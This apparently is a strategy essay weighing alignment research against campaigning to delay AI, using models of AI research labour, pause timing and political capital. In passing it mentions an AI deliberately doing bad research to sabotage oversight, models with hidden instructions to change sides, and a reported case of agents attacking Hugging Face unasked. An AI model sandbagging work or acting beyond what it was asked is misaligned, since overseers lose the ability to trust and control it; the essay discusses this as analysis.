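Suppose AI systems eventually do ten times as much alignment research as all the human researchers together. A field of 600 people and its AI systems would then produce as much as 6,600 people. Adding 10 percent more people (60 recruits) would raise the total by 0.9 percent, or by 0.45 percent if the returns exponent (λ) is 0.5. Adding 10 percent more time would still raise it by 10 percent, because the AI systems get the extra time too.

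With five years left, an average researcher in a field of 600 had to cause a three-day delay to match the value of her own research. If AI did this much work throughout the five years, a delay of less than seven hours would be enough.

AI labour on this scale will probably arrive late, which makes end time especially valuable. Suppose people work alone for four years and AI joins them for the fifth:

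4 × 600 + 1 × 6,600 = 9,000 researcher-years

An extra year adds 600 researcher-years (7 percent) if it comes at the beginning and 6,600 (73 percent) if it comes at the end. One month at the end therefore adds as many researcher-years as 11 months at the beginning.

The factor of ten is an assumption, because nobody has shown that an agent running all year can do as much as one human researcher across the whole of alignment. The spending it would require is plausible. At $4 an hour, 6,000 agents running all year would cost about $210 million, not counting the cost of their experiments.

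Besides recruiting people or delaying AI, companies could use more AI labour for alignment. By these figures, doubling it would raise total research by 91 percent. Persuading a company to give more of its computing power to safety could be worth more than a large recruitment campaign, and the company would give up less than it would by stopping.

### Who checks the work?

People may still limit progress if they have to judge the results. Suppose there are 6,000 AI researchers, and each of the 600 human researchers can properly check the work of five. Together they can check the work of 3,000, so half of the AI work is unusable. Sixty more people could check the work of another 300, raising the amount of usable AI work by 10 percent. Recruiting 10 percent more people is then as valuable as adding 10 percent more time.

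In the August study, people did much of the judging before the agents started. They chose the tests and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each. This was quick because a person can usually recognise a sycophantic answer. It is much harder to judge an argument that a new training method will keep a superhuman system honest.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith treats evaluation as a central problem and suggests using AI for experiments that improve evaluation methods. Better methods could let each person check more AI researchers. But an AI that secretly wants different things from its developers may do bad work on purpose, so people can't simply trust it to check other AIs.

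Human work done now can therefore make end time more valuable. If better methods of checking AIs' work raise their useful output by 10 percent, that does about as much good as having 10 percent more time with those AIs. Developing these methods takes good judgement, which people need years to acquire, so field-builders have to recruit them before automated research arrives.

AI may help less with getting countries to agree than with research. Carlsmith points out that slowing AI depends on the decisions of people and institutions, which are harder to speed up with large amounts of AI labour. For example, more agents can run more experiments, but they can't speed up a legislature's vote by as much.

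AI labour makes extra time more valuable but doesn't necessarily make it easier to get. It could still help with some of the groundwork, such as developing better devices for monitoring chips. Shulman hopes that AI could also advise governments during negotiations, and that a country with weaker AI could use it to cross-examine a rival's stronger model and detect lies. At present, though, a government would find it very hard to verify that another country's model had no hidden instruction to change sides.

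### Would research stall during a pause?

Extra time is worth much less if researchers can't use it. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that alignment depends on a feedback loop in which researchers see a model misbehave, correct it and check whether the correction worked. Under a pause, they could test their ideas only on models no better than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align fairly well.

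Her evidence is the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and relied on theory and toy experiments. She thinks they achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas. She expects a pause to bring another "winter" in which plausible mistakes become accepted because no experiment can disprove them.

This objection is somewhat weaker now, because a pause in late 2026 would leave researchers with much better models than GPT-4. The August study also found plenty to fix in models far smaller than the best available. Each attempt by its agents needed only 30 minutes of training, so a halt to large training runs would hardly have slowed them. Belrose's history doesn't show that the early theorists failed because they lacked good models. They may have been working on a very hard problem that today's experiments haven't solved either.

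She is still right that some failures may appear only in stronger systems. Research on existing models will probably become less productive as a pause goes on, so the first year is likely to be worth more than the tenth. Unlike a complete ban, Carlsmith's standing rules would restore the feedback loop.

### Would AI catch up suddenly?

Belrose's other objection is that if chips keep improving during a pause, developers will suddenly be able to train much more powerful models when it ends. She assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would be 16 times as great after ten years. A jump like that would leave little time to notice and correct a dangerous failure, and she thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from such jumps.

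The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts. At the rate Belrose uses, hardware improves by 15 percent in six months, 32 percent in a year and 74 percent in two years. Better training methods would add to this if research on them continued. So her objection is serious for a ten-year halt that ends all at once, and much weaker for a delay of a few months.

Even a modest catch-up by developers after a pause can cancel the pause's benefit if it shortens the final year. In the example above, a one-year pause at the beginning adds 600 researcher-years, but the field loses all 600 if developers then move faster and shorten the final year by 33 days. If AI labour were only equal to the human field, rather than ten times as large, the final year would have to shrink by six months to cancel the gain.

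Governments could reduce the jump by also limiting chip production, or by lifting the pause gradually. Belrose doubts they would manage either, because chips have many other uses and the end of a pause would become a political fight. Improved chips would let alignment researchers use more AI labour, which would make up for part of the lost time if companies share the chips with them. Standing rules carry less risk of such a jump because they have no single end date, although developers could still stockpile chips while waiting for approval.

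### The cost of waiting

Delaying AI also delays its benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously. For example, someone who expects to live 1,000 more years with safe superintelligence, but only 40 without it, would gain life expectancy from building it at any risk of catastrophe below 96 percent.

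This doesn't mean she should want it immediately, since waiting might make it safer. Let p be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if developers build it now, and m the chance that she dies of something else in the coming year. If a year's delay lowers p by r, waiting improves her chance of living to see safe superintelligence when, approximately:

r > m × (1 − p)

Carlsmith uses 0.75 percent for m, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Bostrom uses 2.5 percent, based on an average of 40 years left to live. Carlsmith's figure suits a short delay better, since 2.5 percent is an average that includes the years when today's people will be old. For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 percent chance each year of a catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

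| What could be lost while waiting | Yearly chance (m) | Fall in AI risk that justifies a year's delay, if p is 20% | If p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living person, Carlsmith's figure | 0.75% | 0.6 points | 0.38 points |
| A living person, Bostrom's figure | 2.5% | 2 points | 1.25 points |
| Civilisation, Carlsmith's figure | 0.1% | 0.08 points | 0.05 points |

Carlsmith gives a rough range of 0.1 to 1 percentage point of risk reduction a year, and thinks a delay could easily achieve this for at least a few years. Nobody has measured how fast alignment research reduces the risk, but his view is reasonable for anyone who thinks the danger is substantial and the easiest research is still ahead.

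Even a worthwhile delay could mean many deaths: about 7 million for a six-week delay, if safe superintelligence would end all deaths at once. If the risk of catastrophe were 20 percent, the delay would have to lower it by about 0.07 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. Adding alignment researchers can make AI safer without delaying it, so it doesn't cause these deaths.

Bostrom partly agrees with Shulman. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it fully. According to Carlsmith, the best slowdown at that point in Bostrom's models is at most a few years, even if the initial risk is very high. The speed at which the risk falls matters most.

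Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, is much more hostile. In *Full speed ahead*, he describes Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom had already limited his claim in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, where he said he was examining one part of a more complicated moral view and would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach.

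Carlsmith thinks it would be a glaring moral omission to ignore future generations, and giving them more weight justifies a longer delay. How long a delay is worthwhile also depends on what happens during it. Safer AI tools might cure diseases, which would make waiting less harmful, but AI might also help people make biological weapons, which would make waiting more dangerous.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and a pause lowers it by 3 points in the first year, 1 in the second, 0.3 in the third and 0.05 in the fourth. On Carlsmith's figures, someone who cares only about people alive today should end the pause after two years, and someone who cares only about the survival of civilisation should end it after three. Neither should wait for proof that superintelligence is safe, because by then each extra year of waiting would be more dangerous than going ahead.

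## Who should work on buying time, and who on alignment research?

A delay can be valuable even if most people who try to cause one achieve nothing or make matters worse. Whether a particular person should try depends on what else they could do and on how many people can usefully work on buying time.

### Comparative advantage

Larsen and colleagues argued in 2022 that a middling alignment researcher does more good by buying time for the best ones. This is an argument from comparative advantage, which depends on what each person gives up. Suppose Ana can either produce 10 units of research in a year or delay dangerous AI by four days, and Ben can either produce 1 unit or delay it by two days. Ana is better at both, but she gives up 2.5 units of research for each day of delay and Ben gives up only half a unit, so Ben should buy time and Ana should do research.

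Larsen and colleagues thought the two kinds of work need different people. Their list of skills for buying time includes designing experiments, building on other people's ideas and communicating clearly. Alignment research needs people who can work with little structure and tolerate being confused for a long time. They thought 6 to 12 months of trying alignment research would often show whether someone had a reasonable chance of becoming one of the best researchers, and that anyone with that chance should keep doing it.

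One commenter objected that most of the skills on the buying-time list are those of a good experimental researcher. The field needs such people to test the ideas of more original thinkers, so Ben's research may be worth more than it seems.

A bigger doubt is whether Ben would cause any delay at all. If his campaigning would bring dangerous AI a day closer, he shouldn't do it, however poor his research is. Larsen and colleagues accepted that both buying time and alignment research can do harm. Three critics thought that sending large numbers of people to work on buying time would probably do harm.

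### Would mass advocacy backfire?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought buying time was among the best things he could do himself. But in a comment on the 2022 post, he said the world would get a lot worse if more people followed its advice. He could imagine people at around the 70th percentile of talent working harder on buying time, but the thought of a community of 10,000 all trying it terrified him.

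Habryka thought political work damages people's judgement. In his view, newcomers who spend their first years persuading others get little chance to learn whether they are right. They are also tempted to exaggerate, which drives away honest colleagues and confuses everyone about the problem. A reader asked why the community shouldn't give up a little integrity to win power, with the world at stake. Habryka replied that people would need clear thinking most when events became chaotic, and that they would still have to solve alignment, a problem on which even clever people fool themselves.

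He also feared that advocacy would speed up AI development. Someone who hears that AGI will be enormously powerful may decide to help build it to influence how people use it. Many talented people had already joined AI companies to gain influence, and he thought this had mainly sped up the companies' work on AGI.

The commenter TW123 agreed that inexperienced people should not rush into strategy, but thought somebody had to work on it. TW123 recommended spreading a safety culture, in which engineers expect failures and watch closely for unexpected behaviour. Spreading this culture doesn't require careful companies to slow down while careless ones pass them.

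Later events support some of Habryka's fears. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that their calls for extreme action without enough evidence made a backlash inevitable. He has a stake in the matter, since he runs a company that such action would have hurt.

His company also illustrates the fear about speed. thezvi argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set an example of responsible behaviour, and that this induces its rivals to race too. But Anthropic has also delayed its own training and helped make a slower pace respectable, so its overall effect on the date of dangerous AI is unclear. In any case, Habryka's fear about speed applies more to people who join or found AI companies than to people who draft laws.

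### Can outsiders make the case?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a different reason for pessimism in a comment on *Ways to buy time*. He had asked at least 19 people to convince him that AI alignment was worth working on, and only two gave him an argument without a clear flaw. Many of the others could not explain why a larger version of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, would stop doing what its users wanted. The existing version mostly did what they wanted when it was able to.

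Shah guessed that about 50 people in the world could make a sound case. He thought a mass campaign by everyone else would mostly spread false beliefs that happened to imply that AI was dangerous, and he doubted they would lead to useful precautions.

The test was small and Shah was the only judge. A commenter, JanB, replied that most people had never practised making the case, and that he could probably learn to do it in one to three months. Shah doubted that many would make the effort. Another commenter, LawrenceC, thought that even a general sense that the risk is real would help. Shah answered that people who are only vaguely concerned can focus on the wrong thing. For example, they might agree to keep AI away from nuclear weapons and then ignore warnings about general-purpose models.

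His challenge is easier to answer now. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Campaigners therefore no longer need a subtle argument to show that capable models can do things their developers don't want, though they still need one to explain how this could lead to human extinction. More people can make a reasonable case than in 2022, but each probably adds less because many officials have already heard about the attack.

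Shah also thought that the companies' own safety and governance teams should do much of the useful work, such as setting safety standards, because outsiders don't know which standards are practical and can't see confidential information. His main claim was that "you can't usefully throw hundreds of people at this".

The pauses of 2026 fit this view, since company leaders ordered them and could rely on staff who knew the systems. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release their companies' most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

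Staff at one company can't bind the others, which is why Amodei wants a law. Writing, passing and enforcing one would take lawyers, officials and inspectors who work outside the companies.

### Do newcomers to strategy do harm?

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, suspected that anyone the 2022 post could persuade to switch to buying time was probably a bad fit for the most ambitious time-buying work. He complained that Larsen and colleagues had reinvented AI governance under a new name without learning what people in that field already understood. He wanted more people who understood both the technical problem and the strategy, and feared an influx of people who understood neither.

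Habryka agreed with most of this, but thought strategy was so undeveloped that a newcomer could contribute without reading much of the existing work. Another commenter suggested at least ten hours of reading and ten hours of conversation on subjects such as the chip supply chain, antitrust law and US-China relations.

Twenty hours is too little time to make much progress on the problems of 2026. Negotiators need to know whether inspectors could find a secret training run, and regulators need to decide which test results should block a model. The difficulty of these problems strengthens Kulveit's case against sending large numbers of people into work on buying time. It also means that a chip engineer or an antitrust lawyer may now be able to contribute a great deal, even though neither would be much use as an alignment researcher.

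Larsen's own move into government policy since 2022 counts against Kulveit's test, although he is only one person and had years to learn.

### Spending political capital

People who campaign for a delay also have to decide what to ask for, because voters and officials have limited willingness to accept burdensome measures. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman agreed with Rob Wiblin that campaigners should choose the measures that add the most safety for the least opposition.

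Suppose campaigners can overcome 10 units of opposition. A six-month pause would meet 10 units of opposition and reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Five smaller measures would each meet 2 units and reduce the risk by 0.4 points, so together they would reduce it by 2 points for the same political effort.

Shulman would rather ask for intense work on alignment, and for governments to be able to supervise AI companies and limit dangerous corner-cutting. He also favours measures that help with several problems at once, such as AI-assisted coups and bioterrorism, because people can support them without sharing his other worries. An early pause is a low priority for him, and he thinks it would probably be harmful even if it used no political capital.

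Some pause advocates reply that political support grows as people get used to the idea of a pause, and that nobody can time public demand precisely, so campaigners have to start asking early. Their critics worry that an early demand will alienate people who might have supported a later one. A possible compromise is to campaign now for a pause that would begin only when AI reaches a stated level of capability.

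The 2023 call for a six-month pause failed, but it doesn't seem to have used up support for slowing AI development, since by 2026 the heads of the leading companies were endorsing a slower pace. Shulman could fairly reply that visible danger changed their minds, as he had expected, and that the earlier campaign had little to do with it.

Modest proposals also meet opposition. According to Ya Libnan, David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, repeated his charge of regulatory capture, arguing that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan more easily than small ones. If moderate rules provoke almost as much resistance as a pause, campaigners gain little political advantage by asking for them instead.

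### Where organisations stand

Among established alignment organisations, MIRI has moved furthest towards buying time. After many years of alignment research, it announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and communications first. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

According to Carlsmith, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that even the smartest people alive are not smart enough to solve alignment. They would use a halt in AI development to enhance human intelligence, then let the smarter people try.

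On this view, neither two hundred more researchers of ordinary ability nor a one-year delay would achieve anything. Only a halt long enough to produce better researchers would help. Carlsmith expects that most ways of producing them would take more than a decade, and would rather use the time gained to make AI systems that can safely do alignment research.

Carlsmith supports both strategies. He accepts that someone highly confident that only a decades-long ban can save humanity should concentrate on getting one, but he doesn't think anyone should be that confident. He also warns against rejecting a campaign merely because it will probably fail, since it may still be worth joining if one more person would raise its chances enough.

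The leading companies also say they want both. Amodei and Altman have made their own proposals, and Ya Libnan reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation". The companies' position is far from MIRI's, because all of them intend to keep building more capable AI.

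### Where should 200 people go?

Suppose five years are left, and 200 people could all either join a field of 600 alignment researchers or campaign for a five-year halt. The table shows what they would add as researchers of average ability for different values of the returns exponent, λ.

| λ | Rise in research output | Equivalent extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 1.7 years |
| 0.75 | 24% | 1.2 years |
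| 0.5 | 15% | 0.8 years |
| 0.25 | 7% | 0.4 years |

If their campaign raised the chance of the halt by 5 percentage points, it would gain 0.25 years on average, less than research gains in any row. If it raised the chance by 20 points, it would gain one year on average, more than research gains when λ is 0.5 but not when λ is 0.75. Because the halt would double the time left, the campaign would match research if it raised the chance of the halt by as many percentage points as the middle column shows.

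The campaign's effect on that probability matters most. The value of the research changes by a factor of about three across the plausible range for λ, from 0.25 to 0.75, whereas the campaign might raise the probability by 20 percentage points, leave it unchanged or, if Habryka is right, lower it.

Two other assumptions can reverse the result. If researchers are only half as productive during a halt because they have no new models to study, a 20-point increase is worth half a year instead of one, and research is the better choice when λ is 0.5. But if AI systems do ten times as much alignment work as the 600 people throughout the five years, 200 recruits are worth only about four weeks. Even a 5-point increase would then be worth about three times as much, provided the AI systems could keep working during the halt.

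Campaigns should recruit from outside the alignment field when they can. At a λ of 0.5, new people need to raise the chance by 15 percentage points to match what they would have done as researchers. If 200 of the existing 600 researchers leave to campaign, they need to raise it by 22, because only 400 people remain to use the extra time.

The 200 people don't all have to make the same choice. Suppose the first 50 campaigners would raise the chance by 5 percentage points, but the other 150 would add only 2 more because they would be approaching the same officials with the same arguments. At a λ of 0.5, sending everyone to campaign gains 0.35 years, sending everyone into research gains 0.77 years, and sending 50 to campaign and 150 into research gains 0.87 years. Shah may therefore be right that hundreds of people would be wasted on buying time, even if the first few dozen are very valuable.

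### Work that serves both strategies

Some work, such as testing whether a model is dangerous, both buys time and advances alignment. In 2022, Larsen and colleagues were especially excited about a project led by Beth Barnes to build such tests. Her team became METR, which now examines Anthropic's internal data.

A worrying discovery can also bring experts together without delaying anything. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to set up an emergency review group, Ya Libnan reports.

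Research can also lower the cost of restraint. Suppose a company will accept a 10 percent increase in training costs for safety, but the best safety method adds 30 percent. Campaigners can try to make the company accept a higher alignment tax (the extra cost of making a system safe), while researchers can try to lower it. Neither effort is enough alone, because a method has to work and companies have to use it. If there is a 50 percent chance that researchers find a method that works and a 20 percent chance that companies then use it, the chance of both is 10 percent. Doubling either figure raises that to 20 percent, and doubling both raises it to 40 percent. The 20 percent chance of adoption is close to what Larsen and colleagues guessed in 2022 for several safety measures, if OpenAI or DeepMind had built AGI within a few years.

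Capabilities researchers who move to alignment research both buy time and advance alignment, as a commenter on the 2022 post argued. Almost all of the benefit comes from their alignment research, and they need less supervision than most newcomers because they already know how to train large models. Anthropic's staff transfers suggest that persuading one chief executive can add people to the field as quickly as a large fellowship programme.

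The two strategies can also compete for staff. Amodei's proposed law would put outside evaluators inside every frontier company, many of whom would have to come from the alignment field. If 60 of the field's 600 researchers became evaluators and stopped doing research, its output would fall by about 5 percent at a λ of 0.5. The law would have to delay dangerous AI by about three months to make up for this, unless the evaluators prevented harm in other ways or learned things that helped their former colleagues.

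### A researcher, a funder and a company employee

With 600 people in the field, five years left and a λ of 0.5, an average alignment researcher needs to cause a delay of a day and a half to match her own research. She could do this by raising the chance of a one-year delay by about 1 in 240, after subtracting any chance that she makes things worse. Even for such a small change, she should be able to name the decision she hopes to change and explain why her help would matter.

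A researcher with a promising idea should usually stay in research. One who runs good experiments but has no research programme of her own might build tests for dangerous behaviour, which would prepare her for either alignment research or work on buying time. If she has made little progress after a year and explains things well, she could join an experienced policy team. Advocating alone is riskier, because she would have no colleagues to catch the mistakes that Habryka and Kulveit worry about.

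A funder has to consider cost as well as talent. At the rates Anthropic pays its fellows, 200 researchers would cost about $380 million over five years, nearly half of it for computing power. Campaigners need very little computing power, so if they earned as much as the researchers, $380 million would pay for 200 campaigners and about 95 researchers. The campaign would then need to raise the chance of a five-year halt by only about 7 percentage points, instead of 15, to do as well as spending all the money on research.

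She could start by paying for one or two strong teams, rather than 200 campaigners at once, and check after a year for signs that they had changed a bill or a company's policy. Such signs are hard to interpret, since several groups usually work on the same bill, but she would learn more from them than from another guess about the chance of a halt. She should be equally cautious about paying for 200 new researchers in one year, because the field has too few people to supervise them.

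Employees of frontier developers have options that outsiders lack. A capabilities engineer can ask to move to alignment, which will usually do more good than resigning. Other staff can help work out how companies could slow down together. John Schulman, commenting on *Pacing the Frontier*, said he would like laboratories to start designing mechanisms for this voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

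If everyone who is worried leaves the AI labs, less worried people will decide whether to train the next model. But an employee who stays in a capabilities job only for influence may never use it, while still speeding up AI. He should ask which decisions he could realistically change. If Anthropic's six-week delay gained about nine days, an employee whose warning raised the chance of such a delay by one in six would have gained about a day and a half in expectation, as much as an average alignment researcher adds in five years.
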